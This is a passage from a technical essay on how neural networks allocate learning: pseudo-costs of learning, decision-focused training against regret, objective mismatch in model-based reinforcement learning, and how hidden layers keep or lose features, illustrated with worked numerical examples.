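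Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy then trained networks on images with 11 levels of added noise and used their model to predict accuracy at the 10 levels halfway between them, by interpolating the utilities. The average error for each design was between 2.7 and 4.1 percentage points. The largest error for any class in any design was 5.9 points, which is the basis for their claim of more than 94% predictive accuracy. They argue that interpolating a network's many thousands of parameters would be impractical. But they do not compare their method with simply averaging the accuracies at the two neighbouring noise levels, so it is unclear whether the economic model contributes anything to the predictions.

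Caplin and colleagues treat the training loss as the utility, so they do not have to infer goals. This makes their test much stricter, though it covers only one network design and three sets of weights.

#### Newer models

Researchers have since run related tests on language models. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) applies the same two conditions to agents built from language models, and again infers a set of possible utilities from their answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked several models to choose among risky portfolios. Their choices largely followed textbook economics, but often changed when only the portfolios' labels or positions did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the results of these tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

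These studies examine what a trained model chooses when prompted. They do not vary the training loss, so they cannot show whether learning behaves as if it had a cost. The experiments by Autor and colleagues come closer to testing this, and they include a vision transformer, a newer design than CheXNeXt. Their results also seem to contradict the feasible-set model, although some of the gap they found could come from miscalibrated reports. Testing the cost-based model would also require using the unweighted loss to score what the weighted networks learned.

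### What a pseudo-cost might measure

In 2022, Caplin and colleagues described the cost as the "intrinsic difficulty" of learning the outcome, and suggested that it could represent the resources used by different mathematical operations. By 2024 they called it a pseudo-cost and warned that it might be unrelated to real resources. Several features of training could produce such a pseudo-cost.

Early stopping is a plausible source of the pseudo-cost, because it limits how far training can go. Caplin and colleagues used the loss on validation data to decide when to stop training, and cut the learning rate whenever that loss stopped improving. If the pseudo-cost reflects training time, the 0.7 networks should have trained longest and the 0.99 networks least. But the validation loss used the same weights as the training loss, so changing the weights could also have changed when training stopped.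 The cost of learning the same thing would then depend on the loss, which the model does not allow.

A penalty on large parameters fits the theory better. Training that minimises prediction loss plus this penalty actually trades accuracy against parameter size, and the cost of a set of beliefs is roughly the smallest penalty among the parameter settings that produce them. Some computer scientists argue that ordinary training tends to find simple solutions as if it included such a penalty, an effect called implicit regularisation. Caplin and colleagues compare their pseudo-costs to this effect, but their experiment does not test whether the two are related.

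The pattern could also arise without any trade-off. Kish's formula puts the effective sample size at 98% of the data for a weight of 0.7, 60% for 0.9 and 4% for 0.99. If heavier weights make training noisier, information should get worse in the order that Caplin and colleagues found. The effects of noise would then appear as a cost in the cost-based model. With three losses, the pseudo-costs amount to two numbers fitted to the results, and may only summarize them.

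Caplin and colleagues propose comparing pseudo-costs with run time, energy use or the number of epochs. They report a run time of about 90 minutes per network but do not break it down by weight, so their published figures cannot show whether pseudo-costs are correlated with run time. A correlation would be useful, but an experiment that changed the suspected cause would be more informative. Researchers could train every network for the same number of steps, with no early stopping and a fixed learning-rate schedule. If the differences in pseudo-cost disappeared, the stopping rule or the learning-rate cuts probably caused them. If the differences remained, varying the number of training images could show whether noise was responsible.

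Researchers should also be able to use a real cost to predict what a network will learn from an untried loss. The general model allows almost any cost, so its predictions are weak. Caplin and colleagues suggest testing specific forms of cost, such as mutual information. Even within the general model, comparing more losses would make the test harder to pass by chance. Caplin and colleagues trained networks with equal weights but left them out of the comparison. Including them would raise the number of possible matchings from 6 to 24.

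## When training for the final decision does better

Autor and colleagues trained networks with millions of parameters, which can fit almost any pattern in their training images. But many predictors are far simpler than what they predict, so they make errors no matter how much data they are trained on. Training for accuracy keeps those errors small on average but doesn't account for how people use the predictions. Training on the final decision can instead shift the errors to cases where they do no harm.

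### Two predictors that are too simple

Suppose a clinic grades patients from 1 to 5 by how ill they are, with equal numbers in each grade. A drug's net benefit, after side effects, is −2 for patients in grades 1 to 3 and 8 for patients in grades 4 and 5. A program has to predict the net benefit as a straight-line function of the grade, and the doctor gives the drug when the prediction is above zero.

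| Grade | True net benefit | Line fitted for accuracy | Line fitted for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −4 | −11 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | −6 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The accuracy line has a mean squared error of 6, the lowest of any straight line. But it predicts a positive value for grade 3, so the doctor treats those patients and harms them, at an average loss of 0.4 per patient across the clinic. The decision line has a mean squared error of 23 but leads to the right treatment for everyone. More data would not improve the accuracy line, because the true pattern is a step, which no straight line can match. Statisticians call a set of candidate models misspecified when, like the straight lines here, it does not contain the truth.

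Both lines carry the same information, since each gives a different number for each grade. Anyone who compared the predictions with patients' actual results could work out the true benefit in each grade and correct the doctor's decisions. So although the decision line leads to better choices, it reflects no extra learning.

A limit on capacity can also affect learning. Suppose a predictor has to forecast how long each patient will take to recover with a drug and without it. Patients who are neither frail nor infected recover in 12 days with the drug and 10 without. Frailty adds 10 days in both cases, and a bacterial infection adds 6 days only if the patient goes without the drug. Half the patients are frail and, independently, half have the infection, but the predictor can use only one of these facts.

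| Fact used | Squared error, both forecasts added | Who gets the drug | Average days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frailty | 9 | Everyone | 1 |
| Infection | 50 | Infected patients only | 0 |

A predictor trained for accuracy learns to represent frailty, which explains most of the variation in recovery times but doesn't affect whether to give the drug. Its forecasts contain no information about infection, so no later correction can help. A predictor trained on the decision learns to represent infection instead. A rationally inattentive learner would also represent infection, because it ignores anything that harms a patient equally whatever the doctor does. This is the best case for the aligned learning premise, since the users' priorities do guide what the predictor learns.

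### Decision-focused learning

Engineers who plan delivery routes or stock levels often start by training a predictor to forecast unknown quantities, such as travel times, usually by minimising squared error. They then pass the forecasts to a solver, a program that finds the best decision assuming the forecasts are correct. In decision-focused learning, engineers train the predictor on the quality of the solver's decisions instead.

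The usual measure of quality is regret, which Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, define as

$$r = f(x^*(y),\,y) - f(x^*(\hat y),\,y).$$

Here $y$ is the true value of the unknown quantities, $\hat y$ is the forecast, $x^*(\cdot)$ is the solver's decision, and $f$ is the payoff. Regret is zero whenever the forecast leads to the best decision, however inaccurate the forecast is.

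Gradient descent cannot minimise regret directly. If we lower the whole accuracy line by 1, the prediction for grade 3 falls from 2 to 1, the doctor treats the same patients, and the average regret stays at 0.4. Regret drops to zero when we have lowered the line by 2, and jumps to 1.6 when we have lowered it by 5, because patients in grade 4 then go without the drug. Between these jumps the slope is zero, so gradient descent does not move the line.

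Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed a solution in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022). They train on a surrogate, a substitute loss called SPO+ that is never lower than the regret but has a usable slope. Suppose the solver picks the cheapest option $w$ from a set $S$, where $c$ is the list of true costs and $\hat c$ is the list of predicted costs. The loss is

$$\ell(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in S}\,(c - 2\hat c)\cdot w \;+\; 2\hat c\cdot w^*(c) \;-\; c\cdot w^*(c),$$

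and its slope with respect to $\hat c$ is

$$2\left[w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)\right].$$

Engineers compute the slope by running the solver on both the true costs $c$ and the adjusted costs $2\hat c - c$. Each training step then lowers the predicted cost of anything the solver picks only under the true costs, and raises the predicted cost of anything it picks only under the adjusted costs.

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give the drug, the formula is much simpler. If the true net benefit is $y$ and the prediction is $p$, the loss is $\max(0, |y|-2p)$ when the drug helps and $\max(0, |y|+2p)$ when it harms. The loss is zero if the prediction has the right sign and is at least half as large as the true benefit or harm. On the accuracy line, only grade 3 has a positive loss, and lowering the prediction for that grade reduces it. The decision line in the table is the flattest line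 with a loss of zero in every grade.

Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that, under some conditions on the costs, minimising SPO+ also minimises expected regret if the predictor can represent any function. But minimising squared error would also lead to the right decisions in that case. The theorem does not cover predictors that are too simple to represent the true relationship, which are the ones the method could help most.

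### When estimating first does better

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches in theory. Estimating first means using maximum likelihood to choose the probability model that makes the observed data most probable, then finding the best decision under that model. End-to-end optimisation chooses the model whose recommended decision would have performed best on the same data.

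One test problem is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose an unsold copy costs 1 and a missed sale costs 9. The best order is then just large enough to meet demand on 90% of days. The seller has records for 100 days and assumes demand follows an exponential distribution, which has a fixed shape and an adjustable mean.

To estimate first, the seller multiplies average past demand by 2.3, because 90% of an exponential distribution lies below 2.3 times its mean. To optimise end to end, the seller orders the amount that would have been cheapest over the 100 days, which is the 90th percentile of past demand. The exponential model doesn't restrict this choice, since every possible order is the best one for some exponential distribution. The table gives the approximate average regret per day when average demand is 100.

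| True distribution of demand | Estimating first | Optimising end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, as assumed | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 | 40 | 0.9 |

Estimating first has the lower regret when the assumption is right, because the mean is a less noisy guide to the best order than the 90th percentile is. If the assumption is wrong, the seller who estimates first orders about 230 copies a day, although demand never exceeds 200, and longer records would not correct the error.

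Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that the same reversal occurs in a broad class of smooth problems. If the candidate models include the truth, the regret of both methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. Near the best decision, regret is roughly quadratic in the errors of the estimated parameters, and maximum likelihood makes those errors as small as possible in large samples. Estimating first is therefore no more likely than training for the final decision to exceed any given level of regret.

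The paper also studies a method that ignores the probability model and chooses the decision that would have cost least on past data. It performs worst of the methods when one of the candidate models is correct, and best when none is. In the newsvendor example, it gives the same order quantity as optimising end to end.

#### Models that are slightly wrong

Almost every real model is at least slightly wrong, so the 2023 theorem, taken literally, would always favour optimising end to end given enough data. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) replaced this abrupt switch with a gradual one. It measured misspecification by $\delta$, the extra cost of estimating first when data are unlimited. In the newsvendor example, $\delta$ is zero when demand is exponential and about 40 when it is evenly spread.

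Suppose instead that $\delta$ were 1 and the noise were the same as in the exponential case. Estimating first would then have the lower average regret with up to about 185 days of records. With more, optimising end to end would do better, because additional records reduce the noise but not $\delta$.

The 2025 theorems cover the chance of large regrets as well as the average. Optimising end to end is less likely to produce large regrets when the model is badly wrong, but estimating first can be safer when the model is nearly right. When the error is intermediate, the ranking can depend on the size of the regret. Optimising end to end does better at keeping regret below a moderate level, while estimating first can do at least as well at avoiding very large regrets.

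*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) also compares three methods when the misspecification is severe relative to the noise in the data. In that case, ignoring the model performs best, followed by optimising end to end, and estimating the model before optimising performs worst.

### Benchmarks with simple predictors

The practical gains from decision-focused learning can be large. In *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026) tested it on a version of the travelling salesperson problem in which the cost of a journey can depend on its direction. A solver must find the cheapest tour that visits every location once. They generated the costs from ten features using polynomials of degree 4 or 6, but limited the predictors to linear functions of those features. Each predictor learned from 1,000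 examples.

The table gives the average regret as a percentage of the cost of the best tour. All three predictors pass their forecasts to the same solver.

| Locations | Degree | Squared error | SPO+ | Neural layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 33% | 10% | 8% |
| 50 | 6 | 60% | 14% | 10% |
| 100 | 4 | 65% | 13% | 10% |
| 100 | 6 | 122% | 19% | 13% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% | 16% | 10% |
| 200 | 6 | 178% | 26% | 14% |

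The last column is for Zheng and colleagues' own method. They first train a neural network to choose good tours from known costs, without showing it any solved examples. The network outputs fractional choices, which change smoothly when the costs change. They then freeze this network and train the predictor through it, so gradient descent has a slope to follow.

The solver probably magnifies the squared-error predictor's errors. With 200 locations there are 39,800 one-way journeys, and the solver looks for those with the lowest predicted costs, which tend to include journeys whose costs the predictor has underestimated. A related task, in which a traveller collects rewards within a travel budget, gives this explanation some support. Zheng and colleagues found that a quick approximate method of building routes had lower average regret than the exact solver in 11 of 12 settings with the same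 forecasts.

The design of these benchmarks favours decision-focused learning, because every predictor was too simple for the costs it had to predict. In additional tests with degrees from 2 to 8, the regret of the squared-error predictor rose steeply with the degree, although raising the degree also changes the distribution of the costs. Zheng and colleagues did not test degree 1, where a linear predictor would be correct, or train a more flexible predictor on squared error. They also trained with only one random seed. Their results show that decision-focused learning can compensate for an overly simple predictor, but not that it works better than switching to a more flexible one.

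Computing time is another obstacle. In the largest problem, fitting the squared-error predictor took about a second, while training with SPO+ took 13 hours because it ran the solver repeatedly. The neural layer reduced this to 94 seconds, including the time to train the layer.

Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues reduced the number of solver runs in another way. One of their tasks is to assign refugees to locations with limited places, using predictions of how well each person would do in each location. They run the solver occasionally to calculate a penalty for each location, which is high where places are scarce. Between runs, the training program subtracts these penalties from the predicted benefits and gives most of the weight to the location with the highest result for each person. This is much faster than solving the whole assignment.

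Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues' method reached low regret much sooner than SPO+ on this task and on another about choosing when to sell electricity. A method that trained through the solver at every step eventually had slightly lower regret on the larger versions, but took roughly 100 times as long. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues also added a squared-error term to their loss to make training more stable, which suggests that even a method designed for decisions can benefit from some training for accuracy.

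### Learned models of an environment

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, has a similar problem. In the model-based version, the program also learns a model that predicts the next state of its environment from the current state and an action, and uses the model to plan. Engineers usually train the model by maximum likelihood, so that it gives high probability to the states that followed, but they judge the program by its reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem objective mismatch.

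They studied two simulated tasks. In cartpole, the program moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in half-cheetah it makes a two-legged robot run. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward a planner earned by using it. When they measured likelihood on data from expert performances, planners tended to earn more with higher-likelihood models, though there were many exceptions. When they measured it on data from the full range of states, they found no clear relationship. A good controller never enters many of those states, so accuracy there does little to increase reward.

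The mismatch also appeared during training. When Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on data from the full range of states, reward peaked and then declined while the models' error on held-out data was still falling. Choosing the model with the lowest error would have meant missing one that produced a higher reward.

In another experiment, they started with a cartpole model whose planner earned a reward of 176. They then adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. A planner can therefore perform very differently with two models of almost equal likelihood. Because the search was designed to find a bad model, it does not show how often ordinary training would produce one.

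#### Weighting the states that matter

Lambert and colleagues' remedy was to weight each training example in proportion to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the path that an expert controller takes. On cartpole, this improved the reward when there was little training data, but made the results more variable when there was more. Performance also suffered if all the data came from too close to the expert's path, because the planner had no reliable predictions when it strayed. The method also requires engineers to know a good path in advance, which they often don't.

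These weights give some states more importance than others but, unlike the 99-to-1 weights on pneumonia, don't change the best prediction in any state. They resemble the weights in the earlier example of a learner estimating three quantities.

#### How accurate a model has to be

A perfectly accurate model would remove the problem, since the planner could use it to find the best actions for any reward. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the harm that an imperfect model can do. Suppose the planner acts in the same way as the program that collected the data. The error in its predicted total reward is then at most

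$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error in nats, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. (If the planner acts differently, the bound has a second term.)

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. An $\varepsilon$ of just 0.0001 gives a bound of 140, which is useless because it is above that maximum. So this guarantee justifies training for accuracy only if the model is extremely accurate. Wei and colleagues note that a model of a complex environment may keep some error even with infinite data, because its capacity is limited or it is misspecified.

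There is also a theoretical argument for training on single steps. A planner with a full probability distribution over possible models would have all the information it needs to choose the best actions for any goal. That distribution is generally too hard to compute, so most programs plan with one fitted model or a few.

### Models built around reward

Some researchers therefore train models to predict only what affects the planner's choices. Christopher Grimm and colleagues set out the theory in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The value of a state is the total reward that a program can expect from then on. If the rewards are known, a model $\hat p$ is value equivalent to the true environment $p$, in the simplest version of the definition, when

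$$\sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$, and every function $v$ in a chosen set of value functions.

For example, suppose a robot pushes a ball, which rolls left or right with equal probability. The future value is 0 if the ball goes left and 10 if it goes right, and would be 5 if it went straight ahead. A model that always predicts "straight ahead" gives the correct expected value of 5, even though the predicted direction is wrong every time. Because this model represents one outcome instead of two, it can be simpler than an accurate model.

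That model fails if the task changes. If engineers dig a hole straight ahead and give it a value of −100, a planner using this model would avoid the push even though it never sends the ball there. Adding functions to the chosen set protects against more changes of task but rules out more models. If the set contains every possible function, only the true probabilities satisfy the definition.

Value equivalence was the most common approach in the 46 papers that Wei and colleagues surveyed, though more recent papers focused on other approaches.

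#### Training the model and the policy together

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, give the model and the policy, the rule that chooses the actions, the same objective. In a one-step version, the model $q$ and the policy together maximise

$$E_q\!\left[\ln R + \ln \frac{p}{q}\right] \le \ln E_p[R],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $p$ is the true probability of the outcome. The second term in the brackets is a penalty for predicting outcomes more often than they really happen. Because the objective can never exceed the logarithm of the true expected reward, a policy that scores well on it must also do well in the real environment. Engineers do not know $p$, so they train a classifier to tell real outcomes from the model's and use its output to estimate the penalty.

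The best model under this objective is inaccurate by design. It multiplies the true probability of each outcome by its reward and rescales the results to add up to one. If an action earns 9 with a probability of 10% and 1 otherwise, the model gives each outcome a probability of 50%. These probabilities imply an average reward of 5, but the true average is 1.8. With the penalty included, the objective equals $\ln 1.8$, the logarithm of the true average.

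Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this optimism helps a program explore because it makes rare successes more common in the simulated experience the policy learns from. They tested a practical algorithm based loosely on this theory, and it performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks where exploration was difficult.

#### The cost of changing the goal

A model trained in this way is hard to reuse. In a task with different rewards, the 50% probability would be wrong and serve no purpose. An accurate model lets a program plan for a new goal without relearning its environment, which Wei and colleagues count among the advantages of model-based methods.

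The predictors for the clinic have the same weakness. Suppose a gentler version of the drug raises the net benefit by 3 for everyone, so the doctor should now treat all five grades. If the clinic adds 3 to the old predictions, a doctor using the accuracy line leaves only grade 1 untreated, for an average regret of 0.2. With the decision line, the doctor leaves grades 1 and 2 untreated, and the average regret is 0.4. A hospital that used the recovery forecasts to plan its beds would also do better with the predictor that used frailty.

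### Which assumption makes the difference

Gans's separation theorem assumes that users can act on the true frequencies behind a network's outputs. Misspecification matters in the straight-line and newsvendor examples because the doctor and the seller act on incorrect predictions as if they were correct. The travelling-salesperson benchmarks are similar. Each predictor turns ten features into thousands of linear forecasts, so anyone with those forecasts and the fitted formula could normally recover the features. The squared-error and decision-focused forecasts therefore contain the same information, and decision-focused training improved the choices made from it without adding to it. In principle, engineers could correct the squared-error forecasts afterwards, but this would amount to fitting a more flexible predictor.

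The theorem's other main assumption is that one of the two sets of beliefs is at least as informative as the other. This assumption can fail when capacity is limited. It fails for the recovery forecasts because one predictor uses only frailty and the other uses only infection.

Training on the final decision is less risky when the goal is fixed, because a predictor fitted to one decision may be worse for another. But a fixed goal does not by itself make this the better method. The newsvendor's goal is the same in both rows of the table, and estimating first does better when the assumed distribution is right.

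Training directly for the decision is generally harder to optimise. Regret has no useful gradient, and heavy class weights flatten the weighted loss. A surrogate loss such as SPO+ can restore a useful gradient, but it cannot supply information that the predictor needs but lacks.

The 2023 theorem also supports the explanation that heavy weights waste data, which could account for Autor and colleagues' results without weaker incentives to learn. If a network can represent the true probabilities, weighted and unweighted training lead to the same beliefs when data are unlimited. With limited data, unweighted cross-entropy should recover those beliefs with less noise because it is the maximum-likelihood method. But the theorem assumes a single best setting of the parameters, whereas a deep network usually has many equally good ones, so the theorem does not prove that this happened in their experiments.

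## Which features hidden layers keep

The example in the last section limited the recovery predictor to one fact about each patient. A real network has no such explicit limit and no penalty for each feature, but its hidden layers still keep some features and lose others because each layer has a limited number of dimensions, training time is limited, and the gradient shrinks once the loss is low. From here on, "representation" means the features in the hidden layers, not the information in the outputs.

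### Sharing a limited number of dimensions

A hidden layer with 100 units produces a list of 100 numbers, so it can give at most 100 features a direction of their own. Inputs often have more features than that. The network can ignore some of them or let several share directions, in which case one feature can be mistaken for another.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. If $W_i$ is the list of weights that connects feature $i$ to the layer's units, its capacity is

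$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The denominator grows when other features overlap with feature $i$. A feature with a direction to itself has a capacity of 1, an ignored feature has 0, and two features that share one unit equally have 1/2 each. The capacities add up to at most the number of units.

If extra capacity never raises the loss, then in the best allocation, all features that get part of a dimension have the same marginal benefit, which is how much a little more capacity would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that shared level at a capacity of 1, and nothing if its marginal benefit is below that level even at zero.

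Suppose a network has to predict $2x_1^2 + x_2^2$ from two features but has only one unit, which computes $(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)^2$. It can represent the first feature perfectly and ignore the second. If it mixes them, the square contains the term $2w_1w_2x_1x_2$, which is not in the target. That term is zero unless both features are present, so mixing does less harm when the features are rare.

The table applies the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues to this case. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and each has the same size whenever it is present. The loss is the squared error.

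| How often each feature is present | Marginal benefit for the first feature when it has the whole unit | Marginal benefit for the second when it has nothing | Best split of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 4.5 | 1 and 0 |
| 10% | 8 | 40.5 | 0.76 and 0.24 |
| 1% | 8 | 4,900 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

When each feature is present in a quarter of the inputs, it is best to give the second feature no capacity. At 10%, shifting capacity to the second feature until both marginal benefits equal 12 lowers the loss from 9 to 6.1. If the features are present in more than a third of the inputs, returns to capacity increase instead of diminishing, so the more important feature gets the whole unit even if it is only slightly more important.

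This resembles reverse water-filling, which also equalises marginal benefits but applies to quantities that do not interfere with one another. Features can interfere, so the split here depends on how often two features occur together as well as on how much each one matters.

The rule describes the best allocation, which gradient descent might not find. To test this, Scherlis and colleagues trained small networks with six features and three units, trying three kinds of unit. The networks largely behaved as predicted, with abrupt switches between 0 and 1 for common features and gradual sharing for rare ones. In a related model from the AI company Anthropic, which compresses its inputs and reconstructs them, many features instead stayed close to half a dimension over a wide range of conditions, so the details of the allocation depend on the architecture.

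Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024 that random starting weights can make a unit respond to several features even when the network has enough capacity to keep them apart (cited in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, 2025). A unit that does this is therefore not by itself evidence of scarce capacity.

### What a network learns first

Even when a network has plenty of units, training can end before it has learned everything it could. The clearest account of what a network learns first comes from deep linear networks, in which each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. With one hidden layer, such a network multiplies its input by two tables of weights in turn. A single table could produce the same output, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it does change how the network learns.

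*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) splits the relationship between inputs and targets into independent patterns, each with a strength $s$. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants is a strong pattern because it accounts for much of what the network has to predict. The distinctions between the two animals and between the two plants are weaker.

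Let $a$ be the weight that carries a pattern into the hidden layer and $b$ the weight that carries it out. The network has learned the pattern when $ab = s$. Gradient descent on squared error changes the weights at the rates

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Each weight grows in proportion to the other. If both start small, they barely move at first, then grow faster and faster until $ab$ approaches $s$. When $a$ and $b$ start equal, with a product of $u_0$, the network has learned half the pattern after a time of

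$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}.$$

A network without the hidden layer has one weight per pattern, and each weight closes the same fraction of its remaining gap in each period, regardless of the pattern's strength. The table compares the two networks for patterns with strengths of 3 and 1, with $\tau = 1$ and a starting value of 0.001.

| Time | Hidden layer, strong pattern | Hidden layer, weak pattern | No hidden layer, either pattern |
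|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

If training stops at time 2, the network with the hidden layer can distinguish animals from plants but can barely distinguish a canary from a salmon. The network without one has learned most of both distinctions. The two networks can represent the same functions, minimise the same loss and converge to the same solution, so the order of learning comes entirely from the path that gradient descent takes.

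The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights. In the 2013 paper, a nonlinear network followed nearly the same curves on one task, though Saxe and colleagues expected the match to depend on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) develops a theory of networks of rectified linear units, using linear networks as building blocks. It cites evidence that depth biases a linear network towards low-rank solutions, which combine only a few patterns.

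If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are patterns, a deep linear network eventually keeps only the strongest patterns, one for each unit. With one unit and the two patterns in the table, it would keep the one with a strength of 3. Leaving out a pattern of strength $s$ adds $s^2$ to the squared error, so keeping the stronger pattern adds an error of 1 instead of 9. In this case the network reaches the same solution that a learner with a fixed budget would have chosen.

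### When one feature removes the incentive to learn another

Cross-entropy also makes it harder for a network to learn a second feature when one is enough to make it confident. The slope of the loss with respect to the log odds is $p - y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is the label. This is close to zero for examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently, so they hardly change the weights.

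Suppose every ill patient's X-ray shows two signs of pneumonia, one with a value of 3 and a fainter one with a value of 1. Healthy patients have the opposite values, −3 and −1. A linear classifier computes the log odds of illness as a weighted sum of the two, with both weights starting at zero. For an ill patient the log odds are $m = 3w_1 + w_2$, and the weights grow at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{3}{1+e^m}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^m}.$$

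Both rates shrink by the same factor as $m$ grows. When the classifier gives ill patients a 99% probability of illness, each weight grows a fiftieth as fast as at the start. The log odds are then 4.6, of which the strong sign contributes 4.1 and the faint sign 0.46. If the faint sign had been the only one, it would have contributed 2.2 after the same amount of training.

The difference matters if the strong sign disappears, perhaps because the hospital buys a different scanner. The classifier then gives an ill patient a 61% probability of illness, whereas one trained on the faint sign alone would give 90%. The faint sign was in every training image and predicted the illness perfectly.

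*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the fully trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features overlap and differ in strength, in a two-class problem trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large parameters. The proof uses a linear approximation that holds for extremely wide networks whose hidden features barely change in training, so it explains little about how hidden layers form.

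They also trained an ordinary network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When a small shift in the data made the classes separable by horizontal position alone, the network ignored vertical position. Training for longer did not help, and neither did dropout, Adam or a penalty on large parameters.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises the square of the log odds instead of the size of the parameters, so the network can no longer lower its loss indefinitely by becoming more confident. They tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images.

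| Training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy, images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network trained with the penalty still used colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, both this network and the ordinary one scored 9.4%. But the penalised network's predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could override colour when both were present.

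These gains are probably an upper limit, because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty using the test images, which they acknowledge nobody could do in practice. On the CelebA photographs, their method raised accuracy for blond men from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. In that experiment they tuned the penalty separately for blond and dark hair, so part of the improvement may come from rebalancing the two classes.

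If the dominant feature works equally well on new data, not learning the weaker ones can also help, because it leaves the network fewer ways to overfit. Hidden layers may still contain a feature that has little effect on the output. In networks that had relied on the background, retraining only the last layer recovered usable information about birds.

### Experiments with controlled features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built datasets in which they controlled which features predicted the label and how well, because nobody knows this exactly for ordinary photographs. One dataset contained images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify the images by one of these properties. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to predict each property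 from the network's upper layers.

Even before the networks were trained, the decoders did much better than chance. Colour was the easiest property to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training made the property that the network had to name easier to decode. The others became harder to decode, but accuracy stayed above chance, so the networks discarded only some of the information the task did not require.

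They then made two properties each predict the label perfectly. When the properties were colour and shape, the trained AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly, but shape was harder to decode from some of its layers than before training. When they were shape and texture, the network favoured shape. In both cases, it favoured the property that had been easier to decode from the untrained network.

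The choice is harder when the easier feature is less accurate. Hermann and Lampinen gave a five-layer network 32 binary inputs. Half carried an easy feature, which a single layer could extract. The other half carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or, the rule from the earlier two-coin problem, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

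When the easy feature was uninformative, the network used the hard one. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more, although using only the hard feature would have produced half as many mistakes. Decoders could recover the hard feature from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and more flexible decoders did little better. Decoders could still recover a single input from the hard half about 80% of the time, so the layer had kept much of that half of the input without computing the hard feature. The networks had only 256 training examples and might have relied more on the hard feature with a larger dataset.

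#### When the network needs both features

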